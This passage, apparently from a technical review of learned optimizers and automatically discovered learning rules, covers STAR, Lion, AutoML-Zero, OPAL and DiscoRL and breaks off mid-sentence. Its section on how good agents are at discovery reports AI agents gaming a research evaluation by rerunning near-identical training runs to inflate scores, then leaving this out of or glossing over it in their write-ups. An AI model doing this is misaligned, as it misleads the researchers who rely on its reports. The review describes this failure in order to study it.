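Each eigenvalue of A plays the same role along its own direction as the factor 1 − ηλ in plain gradient descent. If every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, the influence of the starting point shrinks toward zero and the noise has a bounded effect. If any has an absolute value above 1, the average loss grows without limit as the run gets longer.

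Harrison and colleagues translated this into conditions on the learned part. When P is symmetric, no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value if

- the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least −α, and
- the largest eigenvalue of P is at most 2/λmax(H) − α, where λmax(H) is the largest curvature.

With a single weight and a curvature of 10, A is just the number 1 − 10(α + P):

| Learned part P | A without the added term (α = 0) | A with α = 0.05 |
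|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.18 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

In the top row, the learned part moves uphill, and the added descent term corrects this. In the bottom row, the learned part already takes large steps, and adding the same term makes the optimizer diverge. A designer who adds a descent term therefore also has to keep the learned part small.

The same arithmetic explains why some faults become noticeable only in long runs. If P is −0.0001 and α is zero, A is 1.001. The weight grows about sevenfold in 2,000 steps, which could go unnoticed among thousands of weights that are improving. In 50,000 steps it grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

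Instability also harms meta-training, because it makes the gradient with respect to P explode. In the quadratic experiments, a well-chosen α brought the optimizer close to the best possible result in under 1,000 meta-training steps. With poor choices of α, meta-training took up to 100 times as long or failed.

Harrison and colleagues changed the plain MLP optimizer accordingly. They added a descent term based on Adam and another hand-designed momentum method, and an extra MLP output to scale it. They applied strong weight decay to the MLP's own weights during meta-training, which keeps the learned part small. They also divided the MLP's output by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the quadratic model, the corresponding change replaces 2/λmax(H) in the upper limit with 2/√λmax(H). For a curvature of 100, that raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.2 before α is subtracted. The changes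 added only six weights to the original 197.

The new optimizer, STAR, was meta-trained on 2,000-step runs of one small network that classified pictures of clothing, then tested on two image classifiers and two language models. The plain MLP optimizer diverged on all four. STAR kept reducing the loss, including on a transformer with 175 times as many weights as the meta-training network and on a run five times as long, but only with a suitable amount of weight decay in meta-training. The best amount differed between tasks.

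The analysis can guide design, but it gives no guarantee for neural networks, because their curvature changes during training and an MLP's response to gradients is not a fixed matrix. Celo2's normalized updates limit divergence more directly, since the distance they move the weights can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. The loss can still rise if the step size is too large, and the highest step size that Moudgil and colleagues tried destabilized their Atari runs.

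### Failures that the training loss hides

When a learned optimizer diverges, users can see it in the loss. A failure is harder to notice when the loss looks good but the optimizer has reached a different solution from the one its users wanted.

Huang and colleagues saw a mild case of this on ImageNet, where the learned optimizers overfitted with the amount of augmentation that suited AdamW. Image training usually includes augmentation, which randomly alters each picture to make the training set harder to memorize. The learned optimizers did best with six alterations per picture, while AdamW did best with four. Someone who replaced AdamW with Celo2 and changed nothing else could therefore get a good training loss but a worse model.

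Held-out images revealed that problem. They would not reveal a difference between two solutions that fit the training and held-out data equally well, and which of these a rule reaches depends on its implicit bias. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and predicts xa − yb from two inputs a and b. In all the available data, both inputs equal 1 and the correct answer is 0. The loss is then

f(x, y) = ½ (x − y)²

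and every point with x = y has a loss of zero. From the starting point (3, 1), gradient descent lowers x and raises y by equal amounts until it reaches (2, 2). An optimizer that also shrinks the weights could end at (0, 0). Both models are perfect on the data, but on a new example with a = 1 and b = 0, one predicts 2 and the other predicts 0.

Metz and colleagues ran their 2020 optimizer on this loss. From many starting points, Adam went to the nearest point on the line x = y. The learned optimizer also approached the line but drifted along it toward (0, 0), as if the loss had included a penalty on large weights. Meta-training had rewarded low validation loss across thousands of tasks, and small weights often help reduce it. This tendency might be useful on similar tasks and harmful on others, and the final loss on this surface does not reveal it.

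A learned optimizer's bias is visible on a plot when the model has only two weights. For full-sized models, Metz and colleagues wrote that they had no good way to identify the biases a learned optimizer had acquired, and they advised users to be careful because those biases might not suit their goals.

### Does the optimizer change robustness, forgetting or alignment?

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also choose them for the kind of solution they reach. One example is a rule that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay near zero, and users can delete many of them after training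 with little loss of performance. The rule makes training slower and harder to tune, but it produces the near-zero weights its designer wanted.

Pascanu and colleagues tested how the choice of optimizer affects forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit dataset, one after another, starting each optimizer from the same weights. Shampoo, a hand-designed optimizer that accounts for how weights interact, gave better average results over the three versions than AdamW or plain gradient descent. In a second test, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, even with a smaller step size, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo avoids wasteful movement of the weights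 and so learns each task in fewer dimensions, which leaves less to overwrite. They describe these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method.

The 2026 studies use larger models and mostly compare Muon with Adam or AdamW. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that image and language models trained with Muon handled corrupted inputs better than those trained with Adam. It links this to representations that spread over more dimensions, whereas Pascanu and colleagues attributed Shampoo's advantage to representations that used fewer. The two studies measured different abilities, so the number of dimensions alone does not reliably indicate a good solution.

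Muon's results were less favorable in adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon consistently beat AdamW on small images and was competitive with stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent did best on ImageNet, although more tuning could change that, according to the paper.

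The evidence on forgetting is conflicting. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on new data) caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting with Muon-based methods as with AdamW on one small language model and 2.1 times as much on another. Part of that gap may come from switching optimizers between the original training and fine-tuning, since *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models forget less when both stages use the same optimizer. In a test that mixed clean and corrupted text, the same paper found that models trained with Muon tend to start memorizing before they have fully learned the patterns in the clean text.

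However, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found no systematic increase in forgetting with Muon in tests on models of 1.2 billion weights and on Qwen3 models, even though Muon and AdamW had clearly changed the weights in different ways. The stable rank of a change, which measures how many directions it covers, was between 359 and 656 for Muon and between 5 and 19 for AdamW. A large difference in how the weights change therefore need not produce a large difference in a model's behavior. According to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), the amount of pretraining data can even change which optimizer gives the better result after fine-tuning.

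All these experiments use hand-designed optimizers, and learned ones have had almost no comparable tests. Metz and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used learned optimizers to make models robust to noisy inputs, but the published evaluations of VeLO and Celo2 focus on loss, accuracy and game scores. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet-V2 results come closest to a robustness test. Accuracy on the new images is between 12 and 13.1 points lower for AdamW, Celo2 and Celo2 with ELO, so the three show no clear difference under this mild distribution shift. Nobody appears to have measured whether a model trained with a current learned optimizer forgets more in later fine-tuning.

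There appear to be no direct tests of how the choice of optimizer affects alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), even for hand-designed optimizers. The closest evidence is about the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that learn a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then behave badly on unrelated questions. One model was misaligned after 40 steps of fine-tuning, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its alignment and its performance on the task. The training procedure can therefore affect alignment even when the data stay the same. An optimizer that learns the task faster or memorizes earlier might change when the bad behavior begins, but the study did not vary the optimizer.

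In 2020, Metz and colleagues mentioned a suggestion that learned optimizers could cause "alignment drift" and lead to advanced AI that does not do what its creators hoped. They saw no immediate danger from their own optimizer but thought the possibility was worth keeping in mind as such optimizers became more powerful. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained the same model with a learned optimizer and a hand-designed one and compared the results on alignment tests.

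## Searching for learning rules written as programs

Program search looks for learning rules in the form of code instead of network weights. Anyone can read such a rule, delete a line to see what changes, or copy a line into another rule. The search is harder, though, because an outer loop can adjust a network's weights a little at a time, while changing one instruction often breaks a program or has no effect.

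### AutoML-Zero

Most earlier searches started with a neural network and its gradients and looked only for a better update. The search in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with an empty program, and its outer loop had to find the model, its starting weights and its learning rule together.

Each program has three functions that share a small memory of scalars, vectors and matrices:

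- **Setup** runs once and can set starting values, such as random weights.
- **Predict** reads the features of one example from the vector v0 and leaves a prediction in the scalar s1.
- **Learn** runs after each prediction in training. It can also read the correct answer, from s0, and can change anything in the memory.

The evaluator clears the memory, runs Setup, and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. Afterwards it runs Predict alone on separate validation examples to get a score. The outer loop uses the median score over several tasks.

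Each instruction applies one of 65 operations, such as multiplying a scalar by a vector, to chosen places in the memory. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by high school. They excluded derivatives and everything specific to machine learning, so a program that uses gradients has to compute them from simpler operations.

The outer loop is a method called regularized evolution. It keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs and repeats this cycle:

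1. Remove the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and find the best of them.
3. Copy that program.
4. Mutate the copy with probability 0.9 and add it to the population.

A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, replaces every instruction in one function with random ones, or changes one argument of an instruction. The search removes the oldest program even if it is the best, so a good program can survive only through its descendants.

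Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues generated random programs for data with a linear relationship. They made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each function at the length of a known solution. Even so, only about one program in ten million beat a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent. For other simple tasks, it could be as few as one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear data, and its advantage grew on harder tasks, with random search finding no solutions when the data were nonlinear.

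The search was feasible because the tasks were tiny and each processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The system also ran each new program for ten training and ten validation steps. If the predictions matched those of an earlier program, the system reused that program's score.

### What evolution rediscovered

In one experiment, Real and colleagues generated data with small random neural networks, which they called teachers. When the outer loop used only one teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's formula with its weights written in as constants, so it predicted well without learning. With 100 teachers, no single set of constants could fit them all, and evolution produced code that learned the weights by backpropagation. Chalmers's rules had also failed to generalize when he evolved them on a single task.

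The rediscovered backpropagation changes the first layer in the form that gradient descent gives, but its change to the second layer is only approximate. Gradient descent changes a second-layer weight in proportion to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it, so a unit with activity 2 causes ten times as large a change as a unit with activity 0.2. The evolved code makes the same change for both because both are active.

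The main experiment allowed the full set of operations and ran on 10,000 processes. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, or two handwritten digits. The outer loop used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes and held out the other nine. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the held-out pairs.

Real and colleagues then tuned the constants of the best program and tested it on full-sized images. They gave the hand-designed models as much compute for tuning as they had spent on discovering and tuning the evolved one. These are the accuracies on two-class tasks, in percent:

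| Dataset | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| House numbers | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Clothing | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

The program generalized to three datasets that the search had not used. However, it was compared with weak models, because the search space could not express techniques such as convolution, on which strong image models relied.

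The best program adds random noise u to the input x in two ways, giving a = x + u and b = x − u, and outputs aᵀWb, where W is the weight matrix. Its gradient is g = δabᵀ, where δ is the correct answer minus the predicted probability. The program divides this gradient by its own length:

g / |g| = sign(δ) · abᵀ / |abᵀ|

The size of the error cancels and only its sign remains, so an example with an error of 0.01 produces as long a step as one with an error of 0.9.

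The program also sums the weight matrices from all training steps and predicts with the sum during validation. It has no instruction that checks which phase it is in. Predict ends by loading the sum into W, and Learn begins by restoring the latest matrix. The two functions alternate during training, so Learn undoes the swap before the next prediction. Learn never runs during validation, so the sum stays in W. The result is equivalent to weight averaging, a standard and harmless technique, but it depends on the order in which the evaluator calls the functions. Evolution can thus produce a program that behaves differently in training and testing, even though nobody specified that behavior.

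### Different conditions produce different rules

To find out whether evolution adapts a rule to its circumstances, Real and colleagues started new searches from the backpropagation program and changed one condition at a time. They repeated each search 30 times and ran 30 controls without the change:

| Condition | What evolved | Searches | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise in the hidden units | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
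| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten classes of image | A step size calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two adaptations make sense because noise makes a small dataset harder to memorize and a shrinking step size helps a short run settle. Each could do harm in other settings. For example, the step size in one evolved program shrank almost exponentially over ten passes, so it would be close to zero for most of a run ten times as long. Real and colleagues could see what the code for the third adaptation did but did not know why it helped.

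Reading the code also took a lot of work. Software removed the redundant instructions, and the researchers then looked for pieces of code that recurred in independent searches. They tested each piece by deleting it or inserting it into a simpler program. One problem they had to fix by hand was that a program could use a quantity that varies between tasks as if it were a constant. For example, it might set its step size to v2·v2 because that product happens to have a good value on the search tasks. On a task where the entries of v2 are twice as large, the step size would be four times as large for no good reason.

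### Lion

AutoML-Zero's programs never competed with the methods that train large models. Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum", is the best-known discovered rule that did. Chen, Liang and colleagues introduced it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). They searched only for the optimizer and filled the first population with copies of AdamW. Programs could use 45 mathematical functions and, like AdamW, store two extra numbers per weight.

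Even this narrower space is enormous. Chen and colleagues estimate the number of programs as

(functions)^(lines) × (variables)^(arguments per line × lines)

If each line applies one of 45 functions to two arguments chosen from five variables, there are 45¹⁰ × 5²⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible ten-line programs, before counting the choice of constants. The best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

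Each evolutionary search ran for about 72 hours on 100 of Google's TPU chips. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only about a tenth of them, because most of the others duplicated earlier ones. By the end, about 70% of the statements in the programs had no effect on the output. All the searches together took about 100 chip-months, compared with roughly 4,000 chip-months for VeLO.

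The search tasks took less than 20 minutes on one chip, but the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. A high score on the small tasks was a poor predictor of performance on large ones. In some searches, the score on the search tasks kept rising while the score on larger tasks began to fall. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. It began 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 searches, those where meta-overfitting began later tended to find better programs.

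Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs from the search on a task ten times as large. Only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times as large. This funnel removes rules that fail at moderate scale and avoids testing every candidate on a big model. A rule that fails only at a larger scale than the last test will still pass.

Chen and colleagues simplified the program that the search produced to get Lion. The program applied a clipping function and an arcsine to the gradient, and they removed both after seeing no loss of quality without them. It also calculated a hyperbolic cosine but overwrote it in the next step without using it. Three other lines found a number's sign in a roundabout way, by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result.

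They also merged two averaging steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109, into one with a constant of 0.99. The exact product is 0.997, which would average over roughly the last 330 steps instead of the last 100. Lion is therefore a hand-edited version of the program that the evolutionary search selected, and the evidence for it comes from the later tests of Lion itself.

Lion keeps one running average m of the gradient g for each weight θ:

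c(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η [sign(c(t)) + λ θ(t−1)]

m(t) = β₂ m(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)

The default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The user picks the step size η and the weight decay λ.

For example, a weight of 0.5 might have m = 0.02, a new gradient of −0.3, η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. The mixture c is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012, and its sign is −1. Adding the weight decay term of 0.5 gives −0.5, so the weight rises to 0.50005. The stored average becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168. This average stays positive even though the weight moved in the direction a negative average would push it, because the latest gradient counts for 10% of the mixture but only 1% of the stored average.

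The sign function ignores the size of c, so two nearly equal gradients can produce full steps in opposite directions. With a gradient of −0.17, c would be 0.001, and with −0.19 it would be −0.001. Adam would take small steps here, because its average gradient would be small compared with its average squared gradient. Lion's steps are larger overall, so it needs a smaller η. For three tasks, Chen and colleagues list an η that is a tenth of the value for AdamW or Adafactor (a variant of Adam that uses less memory) and a λ that is ten times as large.

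They tuned both settings for every optimizer that they compared. These results are percentages for image accuracy and average scores for language:

| Test | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| The same transformer with strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

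Two optimizers from an earlier automated search did worse than AdamW in the same kind of test. Lion also stores one number per weight instead of two, which cut the number of chips needed for one vision transformer from 16 to 8. Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

Lion had almost no advantage on ResNets, and its advantage on vision transformers shrank with strong augmentation. On the largest language dataset, models trained with Lion and Adafactor predicted text equally well throughout training. Chen and colleagues considered text prediction a more reliable measure than the language tasks in the table. They expected Lion to offer no benefit with batches of fewer than 64 examples. The search favored rules similar to AdamW because it started from AdamW and lacked the functions needed for more advanced methods that use curvature.

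*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the formula's sign function can also cause convergence problems in some models. Suppose a loss has its minimum at zero, and a rule moves the weight by 0.1 against the sign of its gradient. A weight at 0.05 jumps to −0.05, then back to 0.05, and never settles unless the user lowers the step size. A later variant, RLion, replaces the sign function with an arctangent, which shrinks smoothly toward zero as its input does.

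Lion also changes which solution training reaches. The vision transformer in the second row of the table had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was about two points more accurate on new images. Chen and colleagues suggested that the sign function adds noise that helps generalization. Experiments supported this intuition, but a theory of what Lion optimizes came only later.

### Language models as a source of new programs

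Random mutation has no way to tell a sensible edit from a senseless one. A language model that has read a great deal of code can propose complete, working changes, so fewer trials go to waste. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a general system of this kind. Its loop has four steps:

1. Choose earlier programs and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask Gemini language models for changes, using a fast model for many ideas and a stronger one for better ideas.
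3. Run the new programs and score them automatically.
4. Keep the promising ones for later prompts.

The outer loop is still an evolutionary search, but a language model proposes the edits instead of a random process. The search still uses an automatic score to choose which programs to keep, so the method works only on problems where software can calculate that score.

Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company has deployed algorithms from the system in critical parts of its infrastructure. One early result was a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This makes the same calculation run faster without changing what a model learns, whereas a new learning rule changes what a model learns in ways that a speed test would not reveal.

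Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, applied a similar loop to reinforcement learning. Each candidate rule was code that calculated the loss from an agent's experience, while the network, optimizer and training loop stayed fixed. They used GPT-5.2 in two searches and Claude Opus 4.5 in two others. The language model rewrote one component of a rule with probability 0.65 and otherwise combined two rules, which the system chose for their high scores and different code. Choosing by score alone would often have paired near-copies.

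Sygkounas and colleagues wanted unfamiliar rules, so they banned the standard ingredients of reinforcement learning. The rules could not pair a network that chooses actions with one that judges them, or train one prediction of future reward toward another. The ban addresses a problem specific to language models, which have read about the standard algorithms and could reproduce them.

Testing each candidate rule meant training from scratch five times in each of five simulated environments, which ranged from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot run. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, and each search lasted ten generations. The best rules from GPT-5.2 scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on a scale normalized to 1, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.37 and 0.47, so the scores depended far more on the language model than on the random seed. The paper reports that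 the discovered rules were competitive with established algorithms after a further search for good constants.

The search scores each rule by the best result its agent reached at any point in training, so the score doesn't reward stability. A rule whose agent climbs to 400 points and then collapses to 50 scores as well as one whose agent reaches 400 and stays there. This matters for safety because someone who trains an agent with the winning rule, without saving the best version, could end up with a collapsed agent.

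### Fitting coefficients to a list of formulas

Readable rules can also be found without evolution or a language model. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) returns to an idea close to Chalmers's, in which researchers write down many possible terms and the outer loop finds their coefficients. The method searches for local rules, in which each layer of a network learns from itself and its neighbors. Backpropagation sends information through every layer, which makes it a doubtful model of the brain and can be inefficient on some hardware.

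Their method lists every product of up to four nearby quantities that reduces to a single number. For a layer with input x, weights W and output y, two examples are ‖x‖² and yᵀWx. Each layer's own loss is a weighted sum of these terms, and the layer learns by gradient descent on it. The outer loop backpropagates through the whole training run to improve the sum's coefficients. In the main experiment, it started 512 networks at a time and used only the 64 with the worst results, which favors rules that rarely fail over rules with a good average.

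Perin and colleagues tested the method on three-layer networks that saw only the middle row of pixels in each handwritten digit. They found the rules on digits 0 to 4 and tested them on 5 to 9:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71 |
| First layer fixed to the data's principal components | 68 |
| Discovered local rule | 67 |
| First layer fixed to independent components | 65 |
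| First layer left at its random starting weights | 63 |

The first layer learned something useful with the discovered rule, since it beat a random first layer by four points. But it did slightly worse than principal components, a much older technique that finds the directions in which the data vary most.

The rule for the last layer is short enough to print:

L₃ = 0.01 × (−2.50 ŷᵀW₃y₂ − 1.88 ŷ·y₃)

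ŷ marks the correct class, y₂ is the second layer's output, and y₃ holds the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The first term rewards a high raw score for the correct class, and the second is the ordinary classification loss. The first layer has no access to the correct class, but its formula includes terms from the second layer. Perin and colleagues think these terms may partly replace the signal that backpropagation would have sent.

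However, they print only the terms with the largest coefficients. The terms differ greatly in typical size, so an omitted term could matter more than a printed one despite its smaller coefficient. An auditor would therefore have to test whether the omitted terms matter.

### An agent that rewrites the optimizer during training

All of these searches finish before anyone uses the rule. In October 2026, Bai, Liang and colleagues released OPAL in *Reactive Optimizers*, which works during a single training run. A language model agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in their experiments, monitors training and rewrites the optimizer's source code. It can write a different update rule for each group of weights, change the schedule, or respond to a sudden rise in the loss. The agent carries nothing over from earlier runs.

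Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for someone who has a new model or dataset and can afford only one serious attempt. They tested it on small language models in Amharic, using a standard recipe that nobody had tuned for that language. The score is the number of bits needed to encode a held-out sentence, so lower is better:

| Optimizer | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
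| Standard recipe with a tuned step size | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the tuned recipe | 80.73 |

Tuning the step size across several runs improved the standard recipe by 2.59 bits, and OPAL improved it by 2.37 bits in one run. Most of OPAL's benefit here could therefore have come from a better step size, which requires no new kind of rule. Starting from the tuned recipe, OPAL gained only another 0.16 bits, and a difference that small between single runs could be chance.

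OPAL also did well on other tasks. On a language model with 162 million weights, it matched or beat the best of five leading recipes when Bai and colleagues changed the language to Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz, or cut the batch size to a quarter. Of its results on this model, only those for Chinese and Thai average three runs. On an image generator, OPAL lowered FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.18 to 1.83. One run got worse, so the agent's changes may not always help.

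OPAL's rules are harder to test than Lion. A developer can try Lion on a hundred tasks before using it on an important one, but OPAL's rule does not exist until the run is under way, and a second run may produce different code. Developers can test how the agent behaves in general and afterwards read the code it wrote, but they cannot test the rule in advance unless they pause training at each change.

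### How good agents are at discovery

OPAL's agent had a score to improve and quick feedback. Inventing a learning method is harder, and recent agents have done poorly at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The test compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

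On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. It also slowed training, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs and took advantage of the random variation in scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even though nothing has improved. This is probably reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Both agents recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned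 the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it as the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still bottlenecks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported a somewhat different result on two unpublished papers, where agents completed all the engineering on their own but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

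*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance on a narrower job, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Models worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human expert on each task with 2.3 times less experimental compute, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The human baseline came from 24 experts, with at least two per task.

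These findings are compatible. TasteVal supplies the problem and takes coding out of the comparison, while InnovationEval requires an agent to have an idea, make it work and report on it accurately. TasteVal also measures efficiency, which has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final performance that models reach has doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

An agent that chooses experiments well can still mislead a search if it also reports the scores. In Lion's search, software calculated every score, and a program that scored well by chance still had to pass larger tests. Someone using an agent can take the same precaution by fixing the number of runs in advance and having separate software repeat them. New runs remove the benefit of luck but cannot correct a poor measure, and a poor measure is a greater concern when agents search for ways to align models.

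## Reinforcement learning rules discovered from agents' experience

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the state of its environment at each step and chooses an action using its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action. The environment then returns a number called the reward. The goal of training is to increase the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1. An agent would have to wait until the end of a game to learn its return, so most RL rules also train a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. They usually train it by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to correct another. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 10. The target for the previous state is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10,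 so an old estimate of 8 should rise before the game ends.

### Learned Policy Gradient

People invented value functions and bootstrapping, and earlier searches for RL rules took the value function as given. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left both for the outer loop to find. Their agent outputs a policy π and, for each state, a vector y of 30 numbers that has no assigned meaning. The rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM with weights η. It reads each 20-step stretch of play backward, so that information about later rewards can reach earlier steps. At every step it takes in the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's weights θ move in the direction

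π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − α ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

A positive π̂ raises the probability of the chosen action a in state s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from its target, and α sets the weight of this divergence in the update. LPG never receives observations, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

At the start of meta-training, y has no effect on what the agent does. It becomes useful only if the outer loop learns both what y should predict and how to use the prediction when setting π̂. The outer loop trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds, by backpropagating through a sliding window of agent updates. The predictions came to encode values. A small network could recover the true values of states from y almost as accurately as a standard method learned them. It could also recover values for smaller discount factors, which the standard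 method's single number could not provide. A version of LPG with a hand-designed value function performed much worse.

Agents trained with LPG beat human scores on 14 Atari games, although LPG had not been trained on anything so complex and still trailed A2C, a standard hand-designed rule. LPG lacks the convergence proof that bootstrapping has for simple cases, and Oh and colleagues point out that its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. The evidence that they settle is an experiment in which pairs of different starting vectors converged to almost the same values across 128 grid worlds.

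### A search confined to sound rules

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, gave up some of this freedom in exchange for a guarantee. They kept the value function and searched only for one part of the update, within a family of rules called Mirror Learning. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let the advantage A be how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. A Mirror Learning rule chooses the new policy that maximizes the average of

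r·A − f(r, A)

where f, the drift function, penalizes change. The family's theorem has two conditions: f must never be negative and must equal zero at r = 1, and its slope must also be zero there. The return then never falls from one policy to the next, and it converges to the best possible return. PPO, a widely used hand-designed rule, belongs to the family. Its f cancels any benefit from moving r outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

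Lu and colleagues used a small neural network for f and built it to meet the conditions whatever its weights, so the outer loop could change the weights without leaving the family. The network's inputs are all zero at r = 1, it has no constant terms, and its last layer turns anything below one millionth into zero. The outer loop started near PPO and used evolution strategies to raise the final return on a single simulated robot, a four-legged "ant". A version that started from scratch performed far worse.

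The researchers then plotted the learned function, picked out its two main features and wrote a formula with the same features:

f = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)) when A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r/0.6)) when A < 0

This formula is Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The slope of r·A − f shows how strongly DPO pushes an action's probability up. For A = 1, the slope is 1 at r = 1, 0.94 at r = 1.5 and 0.42 at r = 3. The push therefore fades gradually, whereas PPO's stops suddenly at r = 1.2. For A = −1, DPO at first pushes the probability down, but at r = 0.5 the slope is +0.34, which pushes it back up. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that look bad for now. DPO matched the learned network and beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, using settings people had chosen for PPO.

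The theorem assumes that every update finds the exact maximum, but real training takes a few gradient steps on sampled data, so the guarantee covers only an idealized version of DPO. Lu and colleagues also warn that the search may have overfitted to details of the PPO code they built it on.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to the freer approach with far more computing power in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which appeared in *Nature*. Their method, DiscoRL, trains a meta-network that sets targets for a population of agents. Each agent has five outputs:

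| Output | What it is trained toward |
|---|---|
| Policy π | A target from the meta-network |
| Vector y for the current state | A target from the meta-network |
| Vector z for each possible action | A target from the meta-network |
| Value q of each action | A bootstrapped estimate of the return |
| Prediction p for each action | The agent's own policy at the next step |

The vectors y and z have no preset meaning. The value q does, so DiscoRL keeps one standard ingredient that LPG left out.

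A learning step has three parts:

1. The agent acts and records its rewards, its actions and its own outputs.
2. The meta-network reads these records and produces the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
3. The agent takes a gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

The loss for the third part is

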